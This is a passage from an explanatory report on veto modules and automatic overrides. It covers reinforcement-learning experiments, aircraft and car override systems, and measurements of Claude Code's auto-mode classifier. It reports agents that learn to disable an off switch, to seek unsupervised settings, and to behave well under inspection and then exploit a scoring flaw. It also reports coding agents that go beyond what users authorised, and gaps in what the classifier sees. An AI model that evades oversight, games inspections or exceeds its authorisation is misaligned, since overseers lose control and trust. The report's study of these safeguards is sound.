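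The Sarsa agent has learned to avoid the override, which makes it look more cautious, but it has learned nothing about the danger the override guards against. If it could disable the override for a penalty of k, the risky route would be worth 10 − k, so it would gain by doing so whenever k was less than 4. The Q-learning agent would gain nothing by this, because it already values the route at 10.

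Langlois and Everitt found the same trade-off in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but drinking makes many of its later moves random.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
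| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Empirical Sarsa is the version in the fork example. Virtual Sarsa updates its estimates with the action the policy would have chosen, even if the agent took a different one. Evolution strategies try variations of a whole policy and keep those that get the most reward. Each algorithm got one of the two problems right, because it either accounted for changes to its actions or ignored them.

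Developers can sometimes get both right by choosing which action to record. If the training data contain the move the drunken agent proposed, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of the environment and avoids the whisky. At the fork, recording "continue" even when the override stopped the agent would lower the estimated value of continuing to 5. The choice of which action to record therefore affects whether the agent learns to avoid the override. This works only if the override depends on the agent's choice in the current state, not on an inspection of its whole policy.

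The proof that Q-learning is unaffected by overrides also assumes that the agent tries every action in every state over and over. A perfect veto would keep the agent from ever trying a blocked action, so the agent would keep its initial estimate of that action's value, much as avoidance preserves a phobia.

### Learning to pass inspection

Langlois and Everitt also built a test in which the supervisor inspects the policy in advance. The agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and whether to complete it properly or exploit a flaw in the scoring. In the simulation, the reward is 0 for completing the task properly and 1 for exploiting the flaw. In reality, the rewards are 2 and 3.

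Before the agent acts in reality, the supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3. Ten percent of the time, the program sends the agent to the option it didn't choose, so that it gains experience of both.

All 100 training runs of each algorithm produced the policies below. The average rewards follow from the payoffs, and the last row shows an honest policy for comparison.

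| Algorithm | Preferred task | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy | Real | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

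Empirical Sarsa steered the agent towards the place without supervision. Evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved well during the inspection and exploited the flaw afterwards. Selecting policies by their total reward was enough to produce this behaviour, without any instruction to deceive the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learning agent may be preferable despite its low reward, because the supervisor can easily see its attempts to exploit the flaw.

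The test has only three states, so it can't show how often larger systems would find such a policy. But Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to defeat a filter that was a trained model. Training that scores an AI agent only on the outcome of a whole task is closer to evolution strategies than to Q-learning, so it carries more of this risk.

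### Fear as a penalty in training

A shield requires someone to specify the danger in advance. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues instead tried to let an agent learn from its disasters. They used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the values in Q-learning.

Such a network can forget a danger because it has learned to avoid it. Early disasters teach the agent to stay away from certain states, so those states become rare in its training data. As the network keeps learning, its estimates for them drift, and the agent repeats the mistake. A larger penalty doesn't solve this, because it has no effect once the disasters have dropped out of the data.

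Lipton and colleagues added a second network, which they called a fear model, to estimate the probability that a state will soon lead to disaster. After each disaster, the program stores the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. The fear model always trains on equal numbers of both, so the dangerous examples never disappear. Its estimate F then lowers the value that the main network learns:

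learning target = reward + best estimated value of the next state − λF(next state).

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 5 and an estimated danger of 0.9, a route worth 10 would fall to 5.5, just below a safe route worth 6. If the risky route were worth 11 before the penalty, the agent would still take it. The fear model therefore biases the agent's choices, like the Pavlovian bias in people, but cannot block an action.

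The penalty could also make a good policy look bad. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lipton and colleagues proved that if the best policy visits dangerous states at most a share ε of the time, an accurate fear model lowers the average reward by no more than λε. With λ at 0.5 and ε at 1%, the limit is 0.005. If the best policy spends 40% of its time in those states, the limit rises to 0.2, so the guarantee is much weaker for inherently risky jobs.

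In two simple control problems, the agents with a fear model learned to avoid disaster indefinitely. They got more reward in the games *Seaquest* and *Asteroids*, and had fewer disasters in *Asteroids*. The method helped little if the fear model covered only the last few moments before a disaster, when it was too late to escape.

The fear model affects only training. The finished agent chooses actions from the main network's values alone, so switching off the fear model would not immediately change its behaviour, whereas removing a shield would end the protection at once. An agent trained this way still needs a veto module for dangers that its training didn't cover.

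The word "fear" explains little about why the method works. The permanent store of dangerous examples is what matters, and the results would be the same if the second network were called a disaster predictor. The store resembles the fear memories that survive extinction in animals, but Lipton and colleagues justified it by the known tendency of neural networks to forget, and they didn't use the resemblance to predict anything new. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) also uses a fear-based reward and draws on studies of fear conditioning and extinction in people.

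### A car with a regular and an emergency policy

Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, used a fear signal to control a simulated self-driving car. Several neural networks predict what will happen over the next few steps if the car carries out its proposed action. The fear signal combines the predicted risk of collision with the uncertainty of the predictions:

fear = β × collision risk + (1 − β) × uncertainty.

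If fear is low, a regular policy drives the car and weighs expected reward against expected danger. If fear is high, an emergency policy takes over. It looks for nearby vehicles that are getting closer and calculates how hard the car must brake to avoid them. If the speed at which a vehicle is closing is v, its distance is d and the smallest acceptable gap is m, the required deceleration is

v² / (2(d − m)).

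For a vehicle 25 metres away and closing at 10 metres a second, with a minimum gap of 5 metres, this gives 2.5 metres per second squared. The emergency policy then picks the permitted action closest to the one it first proposed, so it includes a kind of shield.

The researchers tested the car at junctions without traffic lights. It got through without a collision in 98.67% of runs in the simplest scene, 97.56% in a second scene with a car turning in suddenly from the side, and 97.11% in a third with more traffic. On a route through six junctions it succeeded in 94.00% of runs. Its average recovery time, the time it took to react to an imminent collision, was 0.46 seconds in the second scene, 0.53 in the third and 0.57 on the long route.

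They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Every success rate comes from three rounds of 150 runs, so the percentages for the second scene convert to these counts:

| Version | Runs without a collision | Average time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 439 of 450 | 22.3 seconds |
| Regular policy only | 438 of 450 | 29.8 seconds |
| Emergency policy only | 420 of 450 | 23.3 seconds |
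| Both policies, with random switching | 432 of 450 | 28.6 seconds |
| Emergency policy only, without its safety limits | 369 of 450 | 26.4 seconds |

The full system avoided only one more collision than the regular policy alone. Its main advantage was speed. It was about as successful as the regular policy and slightly faster than the emergency policy. The safety limits made a much larger difference, preventing 51 collisions when the emergency policy drove alone. In the simplest scene, the full system had four fewer collisions than the regular policy.

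These runs took place while the system was still learning, so they don't measure its collision rate after training. The collision figures also leave out near misses. In the second scene, the car's median time to collision was 1.0 second, compared with 1.7 seconds for the rival system with the largest margin. On a real road, an unexpected movement could turn a 1.0-second margin into a crash.

Rong and colleagues describe the switch as a competition between norepinephrine, which represents nervousness, and serotonin, which represents calm. In the system, these are two running totals:

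nervousness now = η₁ × nervousness before + γ₁ × fear

calm now = η₂ × calm before + γ₂ × (1 − fear)

The parameters η and γ set how long each total lasts and how strongly it responds. A formula weighs calm against nervousness, and the result determines which policy controls the agent. Both totals depend on the same recent fear values, with greater fear raising nervousness and lowering calm. The switch therefore amounts to comparing a weighted average of recent fear with a threshold.

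Smoothing of this kind can keep the car from switching back and forth, but it doesn't need two neurotransmitters. A useful test, which none of the reported ablations includes, would replace both totals with one smoothed threshold and see whether performance fell. The biology is also inexact, because the system has the amygdala release both chemicals, while in mammals cells in the brainstem supply most of them.

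The comparison with a fast emergency pathway in the brain is slightly more useful, because it gives a reason to keep a quick defensive policy separate from a slower one. Engineers had already used this arrangement in the Simplex architecture, which backs up a complex controller with a simple one. The experiment supports having two policies, but it provides no evidence that copying the brain produced a better way to switch between them.

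### Remembered harm in a grid world

Artificial fear can also last too long. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) describes an agent that looks for food on a grid of 100 squares. Some of the food is poisonous, and the agent can't tell which. After the agent eats poisonous food, the program stores a penalty for the squares involved, and the planner adds it to the length of any route that crosses them.

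The agent may then take a longer route to avoid a place where it was once harmed. It does so whenever the remembered harm outweighs the penalty for the extra moves. The avoidance is a false alarm because the program removes the food after each meal and puts new food on a random square, so the old location is no longer especially dangerous.

Howard reports two examples of detours. In one, the agent made 12 moves when a 10-move route was available. In the other, it made five moves to reach one piece of food when another was four moves away. Remembered harm accounted for 40.5% of the calculated penalty for the chosen route in the first example and 35.6% in the second. The detours added only two moves and one move, though Howard calls them long. Howard doesn't report how often such detours occurred or how much food the agent lost because of them.

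Howard calls this behaviour phobic. The label is more useful than the neurotransmitter names in Brain-SAD because it suggests an experiment. If avoidance keeps the remembered cost high, agents made to revisit the marked squares should detour less than agents left alone. Howard proposes retesting avoided options in this way but doesn't report trying it. Without that test, "phobia" is another name for an outdated cost. The planner also just follows its own cost estimates, so it lacks the conflict of a person who knows that a spider is harmless but still can't approach it.

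Another of Howard's examples shows how fear can trap an agent even if the fear values never change. Suppose an agent always moves to the neighbouring square with the lowest fear value. It starts on square A, which has a value of 0.1, and its least frightening neighbour is B, at 0.3. B's other neighbours have values of 0.4, so the agent goes back to A and repeats this forever. Forbidding it from immediately reversing its last move would break the loop. Other simple remedies are to have the agent follow a plan for several steps, or switch plans only when the new one is clearly better.

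Howard considers such fixes inadequate because they treat one symptom at a time. The paper proposes using evolutionary search to create maps that bring out the agent's worst behaviour. A rule-based governor would then block or correct the agent's actions on those maps, and developers would train the policy to imitate the governor. Unlike a penalty for blocked actions, imitation shows the policy what to do instead and doesn't directly reward it for evading the governor. Howard would accept a repair only if the failure disappeared with the repair in place and returned without it. The paper gives no measurements of how well any of these remedies work.

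These experiments bear on how developers train a policy with a veto module. They must choose whether the training record contains the action the policy proposed, the action that ran, or both. Before they consider removing the module, they must also find out whether the trained policy is safe without it.

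## Field records of automatic overrides in aircraft and cars

Automatic systems have been overriding pilots and drivers for years. The records cover real emergencies, which the grid worlds and simulated cars only imitated, and include two crashes that an override helped cause. The overridden controller has usually been a person, but that is starting to change. In *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, D'Urso (July 2026) reported that the US military was flying F-16 fighters adapted for control by AI, with people supervising.

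### A simple backup for a complex controller

Many such systems follow an idea from *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. His Simplex architecture pairs a complex, high-performing controller with a simpler one that engineers can verify. The combination keeps the safety of the simple controller and gains the features of the complex one (Crenshaw, 2008).

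Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates this with sorting. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that they can't verify and a slow one that they can. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any. When it finishes, a short check tests whether the list is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list.

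A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. In Sha's solution, the system runs a command, even a poor one, if the simple controller could still stabilise the machine afterwards. It rejects any command that might prevent this, so the switch has to act while recovery is still possible. The shields for learning agents apply the same principle, using a set of safe states that engineers compute in advance.

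Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is complex and gives the best performance. Its secondary controller uses rules that Boeing developed for the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

The simplicity of the backup matters more than having several different programs. According to Foo's presentation of *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, dividing a budget among different versions can make a system either more or less reliable. As an invented illustration, suppose a program works with probability e^(−C/E), where C is its complexity and E is the effort spent on it. A team with 10 units of effort could choose among three designs:

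| Design | Probability that the system works |
|---|---|
| One program of complexity 1 | 90% |
| Three programs of complexity 1 that vote, with the effort divided equally | 83% |
| One program of complexity 1 (9 units of effort) and a backup of complexity 0.1 (1 unit) | 99% |

These figures assume that the programs fail independently and that the switch always selects the right program. Sha adds that faults in the complex program must not be able to corrupt the backup or the switch, and that the backup must always run in time.

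### Pulling a fighter out of a dive

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, absorbed in another task, or unconscious because a hard turn has drained blood from the brain. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these deaths.

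MobyGeek's *Pilots Passed Out Mid-Flight, AI Software Got The Aircraft Back Up Automatically* quotes a statement from Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, saying that the software combines precise navigation and data on the aircraft's performance with a stored map of the terrain. The software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began an automatic recovery, and compares that path with the ground below. When the path is about to come too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

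The height needed for a recovery depends on speed and dive angle. If an aircraft travels at a constant speed v, pulls out with a constant turning acceleration a, and starts at an angle γ below the horizontal, it loses a height of

(v²/a) × (1 − cos γ).

An aircraft flying at 300 metres a second with a turning acceleration of 40 metres per second squared loses 1,125 metres of height pulling out of a 60-degree dive, but only about 136 metres pulling out of a 20-degree dive. An alarm set at a fixed height of 1,125 metres would interrupt many harmless shallow dives, while one set at 136 metres would sound far too late for the steep dive.

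In two rescues over Nevada in 2020, the system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground, according to Popular Science. Both pilots had passed out, then woke during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery. Fighter Sweep describes an incident with a student pilot in which the system acted at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The event took just under 30 seconds from loss of control to recovery.

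The designers required the system first to do no harm, second to avoid impeding the pilot, and third to prevent collisions. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, lists among the design rules that the system should activate only when required. Fighter pilots often need to fly low, and an unnecessary pull-up could ruin an attack run or surprise the pilot of a nearby aircraft. Pilots who experienced many unnecessary pull-ups might also switch the system off.

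Waiting until the last moment helps with this because a conscious pilot who has seen the ground would normally have pulled up already, so a continued dive is stronger evidence that something is wrong. In the threshold formula, the probability of danger rises while the harm from waiting stays small, until recovery is about to become impossible. Defence Blog notes that the system has an override function, so the pilot also has the final say.

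In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. Even if those tests represented ordinary flying, the failure rate could be as high as about one in 560 recoveries, at 95% confidence, so evidence from service is important. AFRL credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and The EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s.

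These counts have no control group, but an unconscious pilot diving at the ground would almost certainly have crashed without the system. They are weaker evidence about false alarms, because they don't include needless pull-ups. Fighter Sweep's interviewer had yet to meet an F-16 pilot who disliked the system, which suggests that needless pull-ups are at least tolerable. The US Navy is also adopting the system for its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week.

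### Braking for the driver

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or both to detect an obstacle ahead and applies the brakes when a collision is about to happen. Because millions of cars have it, researchers can compare crash rates instead of counting individual rescues.

In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that American insurers fund, compared cars that had warning or automatic braking systems with the same models without them. Cars that only warned the driver ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often, and cars that also braked automatically did so 50% less often. The override seems to prevent many crashes that a warning does not. However, the systems were often optional, and people who paid for them may have been more careful drivers.

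A later analysis by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government, found that automatic braking reduced these crashes by 46% in cars from the 2015 to 2017 model years and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023.

The system can also brake when nothing is in the way, which could cause a crash if another car is following closely. In February 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Honda cars after 278 complaints of braking without cause. Six of the complaints alleged a collision with minor injuries. In 2024 the agency expanded the investigation to nearly three million cars.

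The original figures amount to about one complaint per 6,000 cars. This isn't a false-positive rate, because many drivers never report a needless stop, some who do may have failed to notice a real hazard, and nobody counted the harmless situations in which the brakes correctly stayed off. The complaints can show that a problem deserves investigation, but not how often needless braking happens.

NHTSA issued a rule in May 2024 that would make automatic emergency braking compulsory on new cars and other light vehicles. According to AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*, the brakes must work at any forward speed above 6.2 miles an hour when a collision with a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian is imminent. In the rule's tests for false alarms, a car must not brake sharply when it drives over a steel plate or between two parked cars.

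Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (April 2026) that litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure whether, when and in what form the rule would apply. The original deadline for carmakers was September 2029. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) made minor corrections to the rule in response to petitions but rejected other requests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asked a federal court to review the rule, and in January 2025 NHTSA delayed the amended version's effective date.

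### How MCAS overrode pilots

On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic override acted on false information. The plane's engines are larger than the previous 737's and sit higher and farther forward, which made the pilot's control column feel lighter near a stall than regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

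MCAS was meant to improve handling, not to veto dangerous flying. But when its sensor gave false readings, it overrode pilots who were trying to keep the aircraft in the air. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, traces the first crash to a combination of faults. MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor on the Lion Air jet, so its readings differed from the other sensor's by about 21 degrees. The false reading indicated to MCAS that the nose was too high.

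The pilots could counter MCAS with an electric switch that moved the stabiliser the other way, but releasing the switch also reset the system. If the false reading continued, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser from its current position, so the limit on a single command didn't limit the total movement.

When Boeing first assessed the risk in a simulator in 2012, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees at low speeds, about four times as much, but did not change its hazard rating. The simulator tests moved the stabiliser without imitating a faulty sensor, so the test pilots never faced the false stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings that such a fault would cause.

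In its assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within three seconds. Malaysiakini reports that the accident crew and the crew that flew the same aircraft the evening before each took about eight seconds. The pilots' manuals and training did not mention MCAS. An alert to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed should have been standard, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional display that Lion Air had not chosen.

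The earlier crew had used the procedure for a runaway stabiliser and reached Jakarta. They did not record that procedure or the continuous stall warning in the aircraft's log, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew about them. The captain of Flight 610 kept control for a time by repeatedly moving the stabiliser back. He then handed over to the first officer without explaining how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer corrected too little, and the force on the control column rose to 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that certification tests allow for a brief two-handed pull.

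After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told operators how to respond to a similar failure. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, emphasised that operators had information about MCAS four months before the second crash, but this information did not prevent it. The Ethiopian investigators again identified repeated nose-down commands caused by a false sensor reading as the most probable cause, according to their conclusions as reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. The NTSB thought a bird had probably knocked off the sensor's vane and criticised the Ethiopian report for leaving out its evidence.

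### The repairs to MCAS

Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide after the second crash. FAA (2020) lists seven problems and the changes that addressed them before the 737 MAX returned to service:

| Fault | Change |
|---|---|
| A single faulty sensor could activate MCAS | The software compares both sensors and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS could activate repeatedly | It can activate only once until the measured angle returns to a low value |
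| Repeated commands could overpower the pilots | A limit on the stabiliser's position leaves the pilots enough control with the column alone |
| Crews struggled to recognise and handle the failure | Boeing revised or added eight procedures, and pilots received further training |
| The alert for disagreeing sensors was missing on some aircraft | The alert became standard |
| A rare computer fault could also move the stabiliser | The flight computers monitor each other and can shut down a false command |
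| A repair shop could return a miscalibrated sensor | Repairs include an independent final check, and airlines had to test both sensors before flying again |

Several of these changes limit the damage from a false alarm instead of trying to prevent every one. Even if both sensors gave the same wrong reading, MCAS could push the nose down only once, and the pilots could still control the aircraft. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* argues that very little had to change to make a mistaken activation harmless.

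Comparing two sensors reduces false activations but makes the system unavailable more often, because it can't act when the sensors disagree. Suppose each sensor gives a false high reading on one flight in 100,000. A system with a single sensor would activate falsely at that rate. If two sensors fail independently, both will be wrong on only about one flight in ten billion, but they will disagree on about one in 50,000. A shared cause, such as the same calibration mistake on both sensors, would make simultaneous failures much more common.

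When the sensors disagree, the software can't determine which is right, so it switches MCAS off. Pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A veto module can't always use the same fallback, because switching the module off whenever its detectors disagree would let dangerous commands through. It might instead hold a disputed command until a person or another detector can check it.

### What made the overrides succeed or fail

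The three systems differ in more than the quality of their sensors:

| | Auto GCAS | Automatic emergency braking | MCAS before the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Navigation data and a terrain map | Radar, cameras or both | One angle-of-attack sensor |
| Authority | Rolls the aircraft and pulls up, but the pilot can override it | Applies the brakes while the driver steers | Pushes the nose down, with no effective limit on repeated commands |
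| Timing | Just before recovery becomes impossible | When a collision is imminent | Whenever the measured angle is too high, and again after a reset |
| Fallback | Returns control after the recovery | Returns control after slowing or stopping | Leaves the pilots to counter it or cut power to the stabiliser motor |
| False alarms | No published rate | Complaints and investigations, but no reliable rate | Two fatal crashes after false sensor readings |

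Auto GCAS gives way when a pilot overrides it, because the pilot is awake and probably has a reason. The original MCAS instead responded to a pilot's correction by preparing to act again, without treating the correction as evidence that its sensor might be wrong.

This lesson doesn't transfer directly to AI agents. Auto GCAS mainly guards against pilots who are unconscious or unaware of the ground, so a pilot's resistance is useful evidence. A faulty AI agent may be active and persistent, so repeated attempts to run a blocked command don't show that the command is safe.

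### Dangers without a closing distance

Aircraft and cars face a small number of physical dangers that engineers can describe in advance. Onboard systems can measure the distance to the ground or the car ahead and how quickly it is shrinking, then calculate when recovery will become impossible. An agent's harmful actions are often too varied to list, and measuring the harm may require facts that no sensor records. For example, if a user asks an agent to delete old branches of code, whether deleting one is dangerous can depend on what the user meant by "old" and whether anybody still needs the branch.

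Many software actions also have no approach phase like that of an aircraft getting gradually closer to a mountain. A single command can send private data to a stranger, so the last chance to veto it is just before it runs.

Some software does allow a version of Sha's recovery test. If a deleted file stays in a recycle bin for 30 days, a mistaken deletion is usually reversible, so a veto module can allow deletions that might be mistakes. It would need to be much stricter about emptying the bin. A data leak can't be undone in the same way, because nobody can make the recipient forget the data.

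Designers of a veto module need to decide which actions they can reliably undo and how long they have to undo them. They should test recovery as well as detection, because an agent that is allowed to change files on the assumption that a backup can restore them has too much freedom if the backup fails.

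## Tests and field data on veto modules over AI agents

Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for Auto GCAS. Anthropic and outside researchers have published several error rates for auto mode, but the share of dangerous actions it missed ranged from about 6% in one test to 81% in another. The tests differed in what the module was supposed to catch and in how many of the agent's actions the module checked.

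### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, which documents the product as of November 2026, and the account that Anthropic published in March describe this sequence:

1. Claude Code applies any fixed rules that the user or their company has written. These can allow a command, forbid it or require a person's approval. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one for every Python command, because they would let almost anything skip the check.
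2. Actions that only read information usually go ahead, and so do most edits to files in the project folder. Users can review those edits later through version control, which records changes to code.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, a separate language model. This includes web requests, changes outside the project, and shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. The fast first stage, which errs towards blocking, answers only yes or no.
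4. If the first stage would block the action, the slower second stage examines the same information and decides.
5. If the second stage also decides to block, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer way without getting around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks a person.

If the classifier fails to give a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. The repaired MCAS does the opposite and switches off when its sensors disagree.

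In March, Claude Code ended a run that reached the limit on repeated blocks if nobody was present to ask. By November, it still blocked individual actions but let the agent keep working, so repeated blocks no longer stop the agent when it has the least supervision.

Anthropic divides its blocking rules into soft ones, which a user can override with a specific request, and hard ones, which no request can override. The rule against overwriting the code's shared history is soft, so the agent may do it if the user asks for exactly that, but not if the user only asks it to "clean up the repo". The built-in hard rule covers sending data to outsiders.

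### What the classifier does not receive

Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations and the output of its tools from the classifier. Tool output includes the text of web pages, where an attacker could hide instructions.

The company also tested the classifier with other inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made it worse at judging overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Showing it only the commands, without the user's messages, produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

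Without the missing information, the classifier can't judge some actions properly. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a job with a particular number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that number in a list or made it up. The classifier also enforces instructions such as "don't push" by rereading the conversation, so a restriction given early in a long session may be lost when Claude Code condenses older messages to save space. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

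### The March 2026 figures

Anthropic measured each stage on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 from ordinary use) | Overeager actions missed (52 from real sessions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cancels about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but also about 11% of its correct alarms about overeager actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For instance, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed change as permission to overwrite shared history.

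With only 52 cases, a 95% confidence interval for the 17% runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52. It may be an average over repeated runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

The interval also doesn't account for possible bias in how the company collected the cases. The sample omits dangerous actions that nobody refused or flagged, which may also be harder for the classifier to detect.

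### How many blocks are justified

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Applying the March error rates to a million actions gives these results:

| | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 934 of 1,000 | 84,915 of 999,000 | 1.1% |
| Both stages | 830 of 1,000 | 3,996 of 999,000 | 17.2% |

So even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, about five blocks in six would be false alarms. That share would fall to 32% if one action in 100 were dangerous, and rise to 98% if one in 10,000 were.

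In the table, the second stage prevents about 81,000 false alarms but lets 104 more dangerous actions through, so it reduces total harm only if a miss is less than about 780 times as harmful as a false alarm. A miss that loses a company's main database is surely worse than 780 false alarms that each make an agent try something else.

However, each false alarm would do more harm if there were twenty times as many. With the first stage alone, an agent doing harmless work would reach the limit of twenty blocks after an average of about 235 checked actions, and a person would have to step in. With both stages, it would take about 5,000 actions. A company could still use the first stage alone for a few kinds of action where a mistake would be disastrous.

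The true base rate is unknown, and it depends on how people phrase their requests. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on ordinary requests that they could complete without exceeding their instructions. Removing a statement about consent from the prompt raised the share of cases in which Claude Code overreached from 0% to 17.1%. That figure counts whole tasks, so it can't be used directly in a calculation about single actions.

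Records of blocks can't supply the base rate either. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false alarms alone would produce the same figure if the classifier checked about 26 actions in a typical session. Somebody has to examine the blocked actions to find out how many were false alarms.

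### People who approve almost everything

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked the user to approve each risky step. Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's March figures, and 97% according to its August figures. Most of the requests were probably harmless, but people who see many harmless requests in a row may stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue.

To measure it, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because the dangerous command never ran. The company then ran auto mode on the same commands:

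| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 (89%) |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 (11%) |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' judgement to auto mode would have stopped only six more commands. Early in a session, people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more requests, they refused about 5%, while auto mode's block rate stayed the same. The drop in people's refusals resembles the way mice stop fleeing from a disc that repeatedly proves harmless.

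Anthropic was testing its own product, and the comparison may favor that product. The testers worked in an artificial environment, so a bad command couldn't destroy anything they cared about. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the test left out the unclear cases that are hardest for the classifier. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either side of the comparison, and a module that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Part of the decline in vigilance could arise because people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests.

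People do better under other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's results imply that the group that approved each action stopped roughly 60% of the excessive ones, the group that relied on a model to review actions stopped roughly 54%, and the group that wrote standing rules in advance stopped roughly 40%.

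The difference between the people and the model could easily be due to chance, but the people did far better than Anthropic's testers. The people had only 18 decisions to make, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal, so paying attention was worthwhile. The standing rules did worst because people chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved most of the excessive actions when the agent asked.

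Many users avoid reviewing commands altogether, so for them the alternative to auto mode is often no check at all. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests switched off. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites other Anthropic data in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

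Anthropic also compared manually approved and auto mode sessions, using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users had chosen their own mode, and some keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Vorwerck, for example, describes a Gusto engineer who leaves auto mode whenever he works on live infrastructure.

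### A test with an 81% miss rate

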